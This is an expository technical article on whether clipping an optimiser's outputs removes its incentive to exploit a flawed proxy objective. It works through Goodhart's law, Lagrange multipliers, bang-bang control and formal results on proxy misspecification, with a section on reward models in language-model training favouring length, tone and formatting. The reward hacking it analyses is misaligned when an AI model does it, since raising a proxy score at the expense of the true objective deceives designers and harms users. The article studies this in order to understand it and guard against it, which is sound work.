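# Hard limits on an optimiser's outputs: why behaviour settles on the limit, and whether clipping removes the incentive to exploit a proxy

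## What clipping is, and what it would mean to remove an incentive

Clipping keeps an automatic controller's output within set limits. When the controller produces a value beyond a limit, the system executes the nearest allowed value instead. Engineers clip the torque of robot motors, the steering rate of learned driving systems and the settings of machine-learning runs. Clipping takes almost no computation, and engineers can apply it without understanding the task. It guarantees that every executed value stays within the limits.

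Clipping is also used to limit the outputs of optimisers, systems that search for whatever output scores highest on some measure. The measure is usually an imperfect stand-in for what the designers want. If the score keeps rising up to the limit, the optimiser settles there, so whoever chose the limit has in effect chosen the behaviour. An observer can see this from outside, but it is harder to tell whether clipping has also removed the incentive to exploit the measure or only hidden it.

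### The proxy and the clip

A *proxy* is the measurable objective that designers give an optimiser in place of their *true objective*. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, describe the two as functions over the possible states of a system. The person in charge cares about one, the goal, but knows too little to act on it directly, and so acts on the other, the metric. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, apply the same distinction to language models, where the proxy is a reward built from human ratings, AI-generated labels or automatic checks. They count a proxy as misspecified whenever it fails to preserve the true objective's ranking of outputs. A proxy that is always exactly double the true value does no harm, because it ranks outputs the same way. *Exploiting the proxy* means raising its score in ways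 that lower the true objective or leave it unchanged.

A *policy* is the rule, often a neural network, by which a controller turns what it observes into an output. In reinforcement learning, an algorithm adjusts the policy by trial and error so that the reward it collects over time goes up. Many such policies draw their outputs from a bell curve, which has no ends, while a motor can deliver only a bounded range of torques. A clip closes the gap. Fujita and Maeda (2018), in *Clipped Action Policy Gradient*, write it, for a lower limit α and an upper limit β, as

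clip(u, α, β) = max(min(u, β), α).

The formula returns u when u is inside the range and the nearer limit when it is outside. If the output has several components, the clip treats each one separately. The limits can be constant or depend on the situation. For example, the driving system in *Comfort by Construction* (2026) clips acceleration and steering rate to comfortable ranges, and at high speed the comfortable range for steering is often narrower than the range of steering commands the policy can issue.

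The value before the clip is the *raw output* and the value after it is the *executed output*. In *DeepUnfolding-Agent*, Nanayakkara and Pokhrel (2026) built a software service that picks settings for machine-learning jobs, some of them on quantum computers, and tested its clipping layer. The layer reduced 9,000 shots (repetitions of a quantum measurement) to the limit of 4,096, and a learning rate of 0.20 to 0.03. It left an entanglement depth of 2 unchanged because the limit was 6. The program that runs the job receives only the executed outputs.

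Clipping is the simplest *safety filter*, which replaces a disallowed action with the nearest allowed one. *FAITH* (2026) gives the general rule, which is to choose the action a that minimises the squared distance to the policy's proposed action, subject to a safety condition B(s, a) ≤ 0 in the current state s. When the condition only sets separate lower and upper limits on each component of the action, this rule reduces to the clip formula. Some controllers use a smooth squashing function instead of a hard clip, with much the same effect near the limits. The version that *Where Entropy Is Measured Matters* (2026) describes for simulated muscles maps every raw value above about 1.47 to the top 5% of the allowed range.

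### Goodhart's law

When people optimise a proxy hard, what goes wrong is usually called Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975, about monetary policy, that a pattern found in past data tends to break down once people put pressure on it "for control purposes". *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) opens with the more familiar wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) credits Keith Hoskin with reformulating Goodhart's remark in 1996 and Marilyn Strathern with popularising it in 1997.

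Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law. In the *regressional* case, the proxy equals the goal plus noise, so selecting the highest scores also selects for noise, as when a basketball coach drafts players by height alone. In the *extremal* case, optimisation pushes the system into a region where the relation between proxy and goal differs from the one observed in ordinary conditions. In the *causal* case, raising the proxy fails to raise the goal because the two were correlated for some other reason. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) gives the example of carrying an umbrella to make it rain. In the *adversarial* case, another agent with its own goals manipulates the proxy, as people in colonial India supposedly did when they bred cobras to collect a British bounty on dead ones.

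These mechanisms do not make every proxy harmful. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that their effects depend on the measure, the feasible choices and the environment. *On Goodhart's law* models the proxy as the goal plus a random discrepancy and finds that the damage also depends on how that discrepancy is distributed. A normally distributed discrepancy does little damage, but one with a heavier power-law tail than the goal makes the proxy and the goal negatively correlated among the top scores. A clip changes the feasible choices but not the measure.

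For example, an app's software chooses how many notifications, u, to send each user per day. Its proxy is the number of clicks, and each notification brings six, so the proxy is 6u. The true value to the company is 6u − u², because annoyance grows with the square of the number sent. At one notification a day the proxy is 6 and the true value is 5, so an analyst who had seen only light use might mistake one for the other. Manheim and Garrabrant mention this route to extremal failure, in which somebody drops a higher-order term because it was small in the region observed, and optimisation then moves to where it is large. The true value is highest at u = 3. The proxy has no maximum, so the designers clip u to at most 5, and the system sends 5.

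### Four places for a limit

The designers limited the software's output by capping the number of notifications. They could instead have limited the outcome, by ruling that no more than one user in a hundred may mute the app; the score, by not counting clicks after the eighteenth; or the distance from a reference policy, by requiring the software to stay close to what a human editor would have sent. The output limit is the main case here, because that is what clipping is. The other three serve as comparisons, because each changes something that clipping does not change.

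Limiting the *outcome* requires a model of how outputs lead to outcomes. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) count an action as safe in a given state only if some later course of action would keep the system within its constraints from then on. A filter then projects each proposed action onto the nearest safe one. This turns the outcome limit into an output limit that changes with the state. *FAITH* notes that a valid safety condition is not trivial to construct, and that if no action satisfies it, the nearest-action rule does not define a least harmful choice.

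A *reward ceiling* is a limit on the *score*. It changes the proxy itself, so that beyond some level, further success on the proxy no longer raises the score. All options that reach the ceiling get the same score, so something else has to decide among them. A satisficer, an agent that aims for an acceptable result instead of maximising, uses a related idea.

A limit on the *distance from a reference policy* keeps an optimiser near behaviour that people already have some reason to trust. In Wang and colleagues' formulation of training language models on human ratings, the algorithm maximises the expected proxy reward minus β times the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy's distribution of outputs has moved from that of a reference model. Strictly, this is a penalty rather than a hard cap, and a larger β makes the penalty stronger. A quantilizer instead starts from a trusted distribution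 of actions whose average error on the proxy is at most c, keeps only the top-scoring fraction f, and picks from those at random. Demski and Garrabrant give a guarantee that the expected overestimate is at most c/f. With c = 0.1, this bound is 1 when choosing from the top tenth and rises to 10 when choosing from the top hundredth. They have no general answer to where a trusted distribution would come from.

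### What "removing the incentive" could mean

An optimiser has an incentive to choose one output over another when the proxy gives the first a higher score, whether or not the optimiser has wishes or intentions. People can still reasonably disagree about whether clipping removes an incentive, because they can mean different things by "the output the optimiser chooses".

Clipping removes any incentive to push the raw output past the limit. Fujita and Maeda set the reward for any raw output beyond the limit equal to the reward at the limit, since the system executes the same value in both cases. *Expected Policy Gradients for Reinforcement Learning* (2018) likewise treats the clip as part of the environment in which the policy acts. In the notification app, a raw output of 8 therefore earns the same reward as a raw output of 5. But if the incentive is defined over executed outputs, clipping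 leaves it in place. The proxy still scores six notifications higher than five, and the clip only stops the sixth from going out. *FAITH* makes the same point about safety filters, which leave the task objective unchanged.

The feedback formula in *DeepUnfolding-Agent* can include a penalty that grows with the number of shots, which a user could apply alongside the cap of 4,096. The penalty would lower the score of 4,000 shots relative to 1,000, whereas the cap does not affect that comparison because both values are below it.

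So the question whether clipping removes the incentive comes apart into three:

1. Would the proxy still reward going past the limit?
2. Does the controller still ask for it, in its raw output?
3. Does exploitation continue inside the limit, or through outputs that have none?

Question 1 is about the proxy alone. If the proxy has a formula, mathematics can answer the question and give the shadow price, which is the gain in score per unit of loosening the limit. But a proof depends on its assumptions, and few real objectives have a formula. We can check the answer against simulations in which an experimenter moves the limit, and field cases in which a regulator or an engineer moved it. If behaviour follows the limit to its new position, the proxy probably still rewarded going past the old one. If behaviour doesn't change, the score may have peaked inside the range, in which case the limit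 had no effect and there was no incentive at that edge to remove.

Question 2 is about the policy, which cannot be determined from the score. Many raw outputs lead to the same executed output (researchers call this action aliasing), so the reward gives a learning algorithm no reason to prefer 5 to 8, or 8 to 500. Where the raw output ends up depends on the details of training, so answering the question requires experiments that record the raw output. Markgraf and colleagues describe one common arrangement as an agent learning an unsafe policy inside a safeguarded environment. This is harmless while the safeguard stays on. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) warns that an agent may grow dependent on its filter and perform poorly without it. Operating records may omit the raw output. The record that *DeepUnfolding-Agent* stores for each round lists only the clipped controls, the diagnostics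 and the feedback, so an auditor reading it could not tell a raw value of 4,097 shots from one of 9,000.

Answering question 3 requires a measure of the true objective that is independent of the proxy. In practice, this favours experiments on learned objectives, where researchers train a proxy from human judgements and use the true reward only for scoring. Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, did this with simulated robots. Their planner clips every action sequence it considers, so all actions stayed within the limits, but searching harder for plans that the learned proxy rates highly still cut the true return by up to 76%.

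When one output is capped, a system may still exploit the proxy through another. A system that cannot send more notifications, for example, can still send more alarming ones. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes how a learned proxy may come to use the length of a language model's answer as a sign of its quality. A designer could cap the length, but Wang and colleagues list an authoritative tone and tidy formatting among the other features that win human approval, and a cap on length limits neither. Laboratory tasks tend to have few outputs, all known to the experimenter, while markets and regulated firms have many more. Researchers in the field are therefore more likely to see exploitation move to an output that nobody thought to limit, although a field case seldom isolates the limit as the cause.

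## Proofs about where a limited optimum lies

A proxy would still reward going past a limit if the score is still rising at that limit. The Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions provide a test for this with any number of outputs and limits. William Karush stated them in an unpublished master's thesis in 1939, and Harold Kuhn and Albert Tucker published them in 1951.

### The Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions

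Suppose an optimiser chooses outputs x to maximise a score f(x), subject to limits of the form gᵢ(x) ≤ 0. A cap of 5 on an output u, for example, becomes u − 5 ≤ 0. Each limit has a number λᵢ attached to it, its Lagrange multiplier. Boyd and Vandenberghe, in *Convex Optimization*, state the conditions for minimising a cost. For maximising a score they become:

- gᵢ(x) ≤ 0 for every limit, so the outputs are allowed.
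- λᵢ ≥ 0 for every limit, so no multiplier is negative.
- λᵢgᵢ(x) = 0 for every limit.
- ∇f(x) = Σ λᵢ∇gᵢ(x), where ∇f is the direction in which the score rises fastest.

The condition λᵢgᵢ(x) = 0 is called complementary slackness. One of the factors must be zero, so either the limit is slack and its multiplier is zero, or the optimum touches the limit. Both factors can be zero if the score peaks exactly at the limit. Such a limit is not binding, because loosening it would gain nothing.

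At an optimum away from every limit, the gradient ∇f must be zero, because otherwise a small step would raise the score. At an optimum on a limit, ∇f can be nonzero, but it must point straight out of the allowed region. Otherwise the optimiser could raise the score by moving along the limit or back inside it.

If the score is concave (it never curves upwards) and the limits are convex, these conditions identify the optimum exactly, provided that some allowed point lies strictly inside the limits. Boyd and Vandenberghe note that this last requirement is unnecessary for linear limits, which include ordinary upper and lower caps. If the score is not concave, the conditions only produce candidates. For example, if the score is u² and u must lie between −1 and 2, the conditions hold at −1, 0 and 2, although 0 gives the lowest score and 2 gives the highest.

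The multiplier also equals the limit's shadow price, the gain in the best score per unit of loosening. The lecture notes *Shadow Prices and Lagrangian Duality* prove this by writing the best score as f(x) − λ(h(x) − b), where h(x) is the amount used and b is the amount allowed. A small increase in b shifts the best x, but this has no first-order effect because x already optimises the whole expression. It also shifts λ, but λ multiplies a bracket equal to zero. This leaves only the direct effect of b, which is λ per unit. The notes describe λ as the price that a firm would pay for one more unit of a raw material.

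For larger changes, the shadow price λ gives a bound. Boyd and Vandenberghe's sensitivity result implies that loosening a limit by t units raises the best score by at most λt, and that tightening it by t units lowers the best score by at least λt.

### The notification cap

In the notification app, the proxy is 6u and the cap is c. The slope of the proxy is 6 everywhere, so the multiplier on the cap must be 6. Since this is not zero, the optimum is at u = c by complementary slackness. *Shadow Prices*, an encyclopedia entry, describes the same situation for a seller with at most X units to sell at a fixed price p. The seller sells all X, and the shadow price of another unit is p.

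| Cap c | Proxy score 6c | True value 6c − c² | Proxy's shadow price | Change in true value per unit of loosening, 6 − 2c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| 3 | 18 | 9 | 6 | 0 |
| 5 | 30 | 5 | 6 | −4 |
| 7 | 42 | −7 | 6 | −8 |

The last column is the true objective's shadow price, or multiplier, on the cap when the proxy holds the output at c. The company in effect faces the equality constraint u = c, whose multiplier can be positive or negative. *Optimization with an equality constraint* works through a similar case, in which x must equal c and the objective is x², and finds a multiplier of 2c, the derivative of c². Under a cap of 5, an optimiser that maximised the true value would instead send three notifications, so the cap would be slack and its shadow price would be zero.

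The proxy's shadow price is 6 at every cap, including the cap of 3, where the true value is highest. An analyst who relied on it would therefore loosen the cap every time. Going from 2 to 3 would raise the proxy by 6 and the true value by 1, while going from 5 to 7 would raise the proxy by 12 and lower the true value by 12. More data on clicks would not reveal whether loosening the cap raises or lowers the true value. The analyst would have to measure the true value at two caps, such as 4 and 5, where it is 8 and 5.

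So the incentive to exceed the cap remains, and the Lagrange multiplier measures its size. For a profit-maximising firm under an emissions cap, the multiplier is the most the firm would pay for a marginal increase in the cap. *The Lagrange multiplier is not the shadow value of the limiting resource* justifies this interpretation for a firm acting alone, but adds that it fails when several agents react strategically to one another.

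### Linear scores and corners

A linear score has the same slope everywhere. Unless that slope is zero, no point in the interior of the feasible set can be optimal, because a small step in the direction of the slope raises the score. The optimiser moves until it meets a limit, then along that limit until it meets another, and stops at a corner. If the slope is perpendicular to the edge where the score is highest, every point on that edge ties, including the corners at its ends.

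Suppose the app can also send emails, and each email brings two clicks. The proxy is now 6u + 2v, where v is the number of emails. The designers cap notifications at 5 and the total number of messages at 8. The feasible set has four corners:

- (0, 0), which scores 0
- (5, 0), which scores 30
- (5, 3), which scores 36
- (0, 8), which scores 16

The software sends five notifications and three emails. The limits determine both numbers, since five is the notification cap and three is what remains of the eight messages allowed in total. The shadow price of the total limit is 2, because one more message would be an email, which is worth 2. The shadow price of the notification cap falls from 6 to 4, because each further notification would now displace an email.

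The number of clicks per email could rise from 2 to 5 without changing what the software sends. At 6, every mixture between (5, 3) and (0, 8) ties. At 7, the software sends eight emails and no notifications. An optimum at a corner therefore stays the same over a wide range of errors in the proxy, but a slightly larger error can move it a long way. Limits on how much of a portfolio can go into one asset create the same kind of corner when the optimiser has a linear forecast of returns.

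When each of N outputs has its own upper and lower limit, the feasible set is a box with 2ᴺ corners. For an arm with six motors, the box has 64 corners. If the score is linear in the six torques, the optimiser can achieve the best possible score using only those 64 combinations.

### Control over time

A controller that acts repeatedly has a harder problem, because each output changes the situation it faces next. Pontryagin's maximum principle, which Lev Pontryagin and his students formulated in 1956, reduces the problem to one choice at each moment. Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues use it in *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?* (2021) to explain why controllers so often produce extreme outputs. Their system has a state s, which changes at the rate f(s) + g(s)a, where the output a must lie between −1 and 1. The controller maximises the total over time of r(s) − c(a), where r(s) is the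 reward for being in a state and c(a) is the penalty for acting.

The principle uses a quantity called the Hamiltonian:

H = r(s) − c(a) + p·(f(s) + g(s)a).

Here the costate p, or shadow price of the state, measures how much a small shift in s would add to the score from then on. The Hamiltonian H therefore combines the immediate score with the value of where the output is taking the system. At every moment on an optimal path, the output maximises H over the allowed outputs. Only two terms of H contain a, so the controller has to maximise σa − c(a), where σ = p·g(s) is the switching coefficient. The solution depends on the cost of acting, c(a).

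With no penalty term, σa is linear in a, so the best output is 1 when σ is positive and −1 when σ is negative. The result is *bang-bang control*, which switches between the extreme values and uses no others.

With a penalty of |a|, the slope is σ − 1 for positive outputs and σ + 1 for negative ones. The best output is 1 if σ is above 1, −1 if σ is below −1, and 0 in between. *AA 203 Lecture 5* (2026), from a Stanford course, gives the rule for any limits and any penalty per unit of output, and calls it "bang-off-bang" control. A larger penalty widens the range of σ for which the output is zero, but never produces an output between zero and a limit.

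With a penalty of a², the slope is σ − 2a, which is zero at a = σ/2. This value is the best output if it is within the range, and otherwise the nearer limit is best. The best output is therefore a = clip(σ/2, −1, 1), which is often strictly between the limits.

For example, a car must travel four metres, starting and finishing at rest, with its acceleration a kept between −1 and 1 metre per second squared. Here σ is linear in time, so it can change sign only once. The fastest trip is two seconds of full acceleration followed by two seconds of full braking. If the car has six seconds and must minimise the integral of |a| over the trip, it accelerates fully for 0.76 seconds, coasts for about 4.5 seconds and brakes fully for 0.76 seconds. If it must minimise the integral of a² instead, its acceleration falls steadily from 0.67 to −0.67 and never reaches a limit.

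Doubling the limits would cut the fastest trip from 4 seconds to about 2.8 and shorten the two bursts in the trip with a penalty of |a| to 0.35 seconds each. The trip with a penalty of a² would not change.

The exception to bang-bang control is a *singular arc*, a stretch of time in which σ stays at zero. The Hamiltonian then doesn't depend on a, so the principle does not determine the output. Suppose the output a is the rate of change of s, the reward is −s², and s starts at 2. The controller moves s at full speed for two seconds until it reaches zero, then keeps it there with a = 0. That output is in the middle of the range even though the reward doesn't penalise large outputs. A controller restricted to −1 and 1 would have to switch infinitely often to hold s at zero, which control theorists call chattering.

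Seyde and colleagues rule out singular arcs on the condition that the system is linear, unchanging over time and controllable. This condition is enough for minimum-time problems with a single output, such as finding the fastest car trip, but not for every reward. The system with reward −s² meets the condition and still has a singular arc.

### What keeps an optimum off the limit

Several features of a problem can keep the best output inside its range:

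- The score peaks before the limit, as the true value of notifications does at 3.
- The cost of output rises steeply enough. If the designers subtract ku² from the notification proxy, its peak moves to 3/k, which is below a cap of 5 only when k is greater than 0.6.
- The cost has a kink at zero, as |a| does, and the gain from acting is too small to cover it.
- The controller has a target state and has reached it, so further output in either direction would do harm.
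- Another limit stops the optimiser first. A limit of 4 on the total number of messages would leave a notification cap of 5 slack.

A constant penalty per notification does not belong on this list. A penalty of k changes the proxy to (6 − k)u, which is still a straight line, so the software sends the maximum when k is below 6 and nothing when k is above 6.

### Clipping afterwards and optimising with the limit known

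A designer can optimise without the limit and then clip the answer, or build the limit into the optimisation. For one output and a concave score, both methods give the same result, because the score rises towards its peak, so the allowed value nearest the peak is the best one. The results can differ when two or more outputs interact.

Consider the score −(x − 3)² − (x − y)². The first term is highest when x is 3, and the second when x and y are equal. Without limits, the optimum is (3, 3), which scores 0. Suppose the designer requires x ≤ 1. Clipping (3, 3) gives (1, 3), which scores −4 − 4 = −8. Optimising within the limit gives (1, 1), which scores −4.

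The clipped point, (1, 3), fails the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions. The slope in y there is −4, and no limit on y balances it, so lowering y would raise the score. At (1, 1), the slope in y is zero and the slope in x is 4, which is the shadow price of the limit. Clipping gives (1, 3) because it is the allowed point nearest to (3, 3), but the nearest allowed point does not necessarily have the highest score.

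Controllers that act over time run into the same difficulty, even with one output. Suppose the car must cover its four metres in 4.5 seconds while minimising the integral of a² over time. Without limits, the best plan starts with an acceleration of about 1.19. If the system clips that plan to 1, the car comes to rest after 3.86 metres. A controller that plans with the limit starts from a raw value of about 1.26, which is also clipped to 1, but it stays at the limit for longer and so makes up the missing distance. The rule a = clip(σ/2, −1, 1) holds in both cases, but σ depends on the costate, which depends on every limit the car will reach later.

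A clip on one output therefore affects the others only if the optimiser takes it into account. With the limit on x, the optimiser that accounted for it moved y from 3 to 1 and recovered half of the lost score, although y itself was unlimited. Designers want this if the score is a faithful measure, but if it is a flawed proxy, accounting for the limit also helps the optimiser recover proxy score through uncapped outputs.

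### When a limit and a penalty give the same optimum

In a concave problem, a designer can replace a binding limit with a penalty weighted by the limit's multiplier. If x* is the limited optimum and λ* is the multiplier there, the penalised score is f(x) − λ*g(x). By the condition on ∇f, the gradient of this score is zero at x*. Since the score is concave, x* maximises it even with no limit in place.

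In the example with two outputs, the shadow price was 4, so the penalised score is −(x − 3)² − (x − y)² − 4(x − 1). This score is highest at (1, 1), which is also the optimum under the limit.

An observer who saw only the output (1, 1) could not tell whether the designer had used the penalty or the limit. Under the penalty, a small increase in x above 1 no longer raises the score, so the designer seems to have removed the incentive. Under the limit, the score would still rise by 4 per unit, but the limit keeps x from going above 1. Behaviour at a single setting therefore cannot show whether an incentive is still there.

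If the designer loosens the limit from 1 to 2, the limited optimiser moves to (2, 2), while the penalised one, which has no limit, stays at (1, 1). A change in the score moves the output under a fixed charge, but under a limit it changes only the strength of the incentive. Suppose the score's first term peaks at x = 4 instead, with the limit still at 1. The limited optimiser stays at (1, 1) and its shadow price rises to 6. The penalised optimiser moves to (2, 2), because a charge of 4 is no longer enough to keep it at (1, 1).

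The penalty also reproduces any mistake in the limit. Its size, 4, came from the proxy and from somebody's decision to stop x at 1, so if 1 was the wrong limit, the penalty leads to the same wrong value. Removing the marginal incentive does not by itself bring the score closer to the true objective.

For a linear score, the equivalence is much weaker. With a cap of c on notifications, the penalised proxy is 6u − 6(u − c), which equals 6c for every u. Every number of notifications is therefore equally good, including the cap, and the penalty gives the software no reason to choose the cap. In Boyd and Vandenberghe's general treatment of linear problems, the penalised objective is likewise constant at the optimal multipliers.

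For scores that curve upwards, the equivalence between a cap and a constant charge per unit can fail completely. Suppose the score is u², u can range from 0 to 10, and a cap holds u to at most 5. The shadow price at the cap is 10. Replacing the cap with a charge of 10 per unit changes the score to u² − 10u, which is zero at both 0 and 10. Its lowest value, −25, is at 5, the point the cap selects. No other constant charge reproduces the cap either, because the best point is always at 0 or 10.

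### What the proofs assume

All these results describe an exact optimiser, which finds the best allowed output and stays there. A learning algorithm improves in small steps, and it may stop early, settle on a local peak, or keep varying its outputs at random to explore. If a controller has not reached the limit, its score may therefore peak inside the range, or it may not have finished improving. Trained policies do often go to their limits, but that is a finding about particular algorithms and tasks.

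The derivation of bang-bang control also requires that the output enter the system's motion linearly and that time be continuous. If a car's engine pulled hardest with the pedal halfway down, the best pedal position for speeding up would be halfway, even with no penalty for pressing the pedal. Digital controllers act in steps, and Seyde and colleagues point out that the principle does not carry over to discrete time without extra assumptions, such as a convex set of allowed outputs. They treat it as a good approximation for controllers that act many times a second.

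The proofs also assume a known objective. The notification proxy has a slope of 6 because its formula is 6u. A proxy trained on human ratings is usually a large neural network. A computer can calculate its slope at any given output, but the slope may change abruptly a short distance away. The true objective usually has no formula, so filling in the last column of the notification table requires measuring what happens at different caps.

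## Proofs and arguments about limits on a wrong objective

The Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions locate the optimum of a single score. When that score is a proxy, designers also need to know how the true objective changes as an optimiser approaches the proxy's optimum. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) gives a geometric account in which the true objective can improve until the optimiser reaches a limit, and then decline.

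### Policies as points and rewards as directions

Karwowski and colleagues study Markov decision processes with finitely many states and actions. A controller in state s takes an action a, and the two together determine the probabilities of the next state. A discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. For each policy, the researchers add up how often it takes each action in each state:

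η(s, a) = Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a).

These numbers form the policy's occupancy measure. The policy's expected total reward is the sum of η(s, a) × R(s, a) over all states and actions, where R is the reward function. This sum is linear in η, however complicated the policy is. Each policy can therefore be treated as a point in space, with the reward function giving a direction in which the total rises.

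The points fill a convex polytope, a solid with flat walls. Every corner is a policy that always takes the same action in a given state. With two states and two actions in each, the polytope is a polygon. The walls exist because no action can have a frequency below zero, so an optimiser reaches a wall when it stops using some action in some state.

Nobody set the polytope's boundaries as limits, but the same account applies to clips. If the outputs come in discrete steps, a clip sets the frequency of every output beyond the limit to zero. This confines the executed behaviour to one face of the polytope, which is itself a smaller polytope.

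The angle θ between the directions of the proxy and the true reward measures how much they disagree. When θ is zero, the two rank all policies identically. Away from the walls, the fastest way to raise the proxy is to move straight along its direction, which also raises the true reward if θ is below 90 degrees. At a wall, the path has to turn and follow the wall. The new direction still raises the proxy but may lower the true reward, though only if θ is larger than the angle between the proxy's direction and the perpendicular to the wall. The path may meet many walls, and each turn reduces the proxy gained per unit of distance and makes a fall in true reward more likely.

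### A shared budget and separate clips

Suppose an optimiser controls two outputs, x and y, and starts at (0, 0). The outputs share a budget, x + y ≤ 4, and neither can be negative. The proxy is 2x + y and the true value is x + 2y, so both outputs are useful but the proxy overweights x relative to y. The directions in which the proxy and the true value increase fastest are about 37 degrees apart.

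The optimiser moves in the direction (2, 1) until it reaches the budget line at (2.67, 1.33). The proxy is now 6.67 and the true value 5.33. From there it can raise the proxy only by trading y for x. Each unit traded adds 1 to the proxy and subtracts 1 from the true value. It stops at (4, 0), where the proxy is 8 and the true value is 4.

This example replaces the budget with separate clips, x ≤ 2 and y ≤ 6. The proxy is 3x + y and the true value is 2x − y, so y is harmful. The optimiser moves in the direction (3, 1) and reaches the clip on x at (2, 0.67), where the true value is 3.33. So far, the harm from y is small compared with the benefit from x. The optimiser can now increase the proxy only by raising y, so it raises y to 6. This increases the proxy from 6.67 to 12 and reduces the true value to −2.

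Without the clip on x, the true value would have kept rising along the original path, by 5 for every 10 added to the proxy. The proxy was already wrong about y, but the clip on x stopped the useful output from outweighing that error. The final true value is 4 minus the clip on y, so the size of that clip determines the damage. A clip of 1 would have left the true value at 3.

Separate clips tolerate some proxy errors that a shared budget does not. If the scores are linear, each output goes to its upper limit when its proxy weight is positive and to its lower limit when the weight is negative, so only the signs of the proxy's weights have to be right. With the first example's proxy and true value and the clips x ≤ 2 and y ≤ 6, the true value rises to 14, the highest the clips allow. Under a shared budget, the proxy must also rank first the output that gives the most true value per unit of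 budget.

### Stopping before the fall

Karwowski and colleagues derive a rule for stopping in time. It requires an upper bound on θ. The optimiser should stop when its next step would raise the proxy, per unit of distance, by less than

sin θ × ‖R₁‖,

where ‖R₁‖ is the length of the proxy's reward vector within the polytope's own dimensions. (Their pseudocode prints this inequality the wrong way round, but their formal statement has it right.) Beyond this point, at least one possible true reward within the angle θ would fall.

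In the budget example, sin θ is 0.6 and the length of (2, 1) is 2.24, so the threshold is 1.34. The first stretch gains 2.24 per unit of distance, which is above the threshold. The stretch along the budget line gains 0.71, which is below it, so the rule stops the optimiser at the line, with a true value of 5.33. In the clip example, θ is 45 degrees and the threshold is 2.24. The stretch along the clip gains 1 per unit of distance, so the optimiser stops at the clip, with a true value of 3.33.

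This caution can also lose true reward. Suppose the true value in the budget example had been 3x + y, which is 8 degrees from the proxy, but the designers knew only that θ was at most 37 degrees. They would stop at the budget line with a true value of 9.33, although continuing would have raised it to 12.

To see how often the fall occurs, the researchers simulated grid worlds, a grid with a cliff, branching trees and randomly generated environments. They drew a true reward and a second reward at random, blended the two in different proportions to make ten proxies, and optimised each with increasing strength. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 runs. This percentage depends on how they generated the rewards, so it does not estimate how often real proxies fail. Their stopping rule prevented the fall in every run, but the average loss of true reward ranged from 10% in the random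 environments to 44% in the cliff environment.

An algorithm that adjusts a neural network's weights may not follow the steepest path through the polytope. Karwowski and colleagues point out that the rule still prevents the fall in that case, although it may stop the optimiser at a less than ideal point. The rule does need a correct bound on θ, and may give no protection if the bound is too small. A correct bound is hard to obtain because the angle depends on how the two rewards compare across all states and actions, including those that ordinary behaviour never reaches. For example, the colonial bounty on cobras matched its purpose well while people only killed wild snakes, and nobody could have learned from records of that period how badly it would match once people bred them.

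Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance for general-purpose AI, because developers have no mathematical description of the gap between what they intend and what a trained system does. A bound on θ would be such a description, so the disagreement is about whether anyone can obtain one. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the bound from the data used to learn the reward, or from expensive expert judgements of the true reward.

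### Attributes that the proxy leaves out

A proxy often goes wrong because it leaves out things people value. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a world with L attributes that people value. The true utility U rises with every attribute. A resource constraint C(s) ≤ 0, in which C also rises with every attribute, stops them from all growing at once. Each attribute also has a lower bound. The proxy depends on only some of the L attributes and rises with each of those.

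Their example is a system that recommends online content. The four attributes are advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. The true utility is their sum, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement. Suppose the attributes start at 1, 1, 7 and 7, for a total of 16, and cannot go below zero. If the system shifts resources evenly from the last two to the first two, the total rises to 20 when all four are at 5, then falls to 14.1 by the time revenue and engagement are at 7.07 and the others are at zero.

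Their first theorem is that if the optimisation settles at some point, every unmentioned attribute is at its lower bound there. They prove this by contradiction. Suppose an unmentioned attribute were still above its bound. The optimiser could lower it slightly and use the freed resource to raise an attribute in the proxy. That would increase the proxy, so the optimisation could not have settled.

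Settling at the lower bounds need not be a disaster, but the second theorem gives the condition under which it can become arbitrarily bad. For every level u, the set of feasible states with a utility of at least u must be compact, which here means that it is bounded in every direction. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. If and only if this condition holds, optimising any incomplete proxy drives utility to u or below, for every u, provided that the lower bound on some unmentioned attribute is low enough.

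For example, let the proxy be x, let k be an unmentioned attribute, and let x + k be at most 10. If the true utility is simply x + k, trading one for the other costs nothing, and the total stays at 10 however low k goes. The condition fails because the states with a total of 10 form an endless line. Now let the true utility be −e⁻ˣ − e⁻ᵏ, so that a shortage of either attribute hurts more and more. The best state is x = k = 5, with a utility of −0.013. The optimiser instead drives k to its lower bound:

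| Lower bound on k | Final x | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | −0.05 |
| 0 | 10 | −1.0 |
| −2 | 12 | −7.4 |
| −5 | 15 | −148 |

The proxy and the incentive to lower k are the same in every row. The amount of damage depends only on the lower bound.

If x were capped at 6, however, the optimiser would gain nothing by pushing k below 4, because no attribute in the proxy could use the freed resource. The proof of the first theorem would then fail, and every value of k from its lower bound up to 4 would give the same score. But if the proxy also included a third, uncapped attribute, the optimiser would again push k to its lower bound and spend the freed resource on that attribute. Caps therefore remove the reason for lowering the unmentioned attributes further only when every attribute in the proxy has one. Even then, they give the optimiser no reason to keep k high.

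Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider a system that holds every attribute the proxy omits at its starting value. If the proxy equals the true utility with those attributes fixed, any gain in the proxy is an equal gain in utility. They acknowledge that holding the attributes fixed is hard, because the omitted ones are presumably numerous and unknown. An engineer who could list them well enough to limit them could also have put them in the proxy, unless setting limits was easier than deciding how much each attribute is worth.

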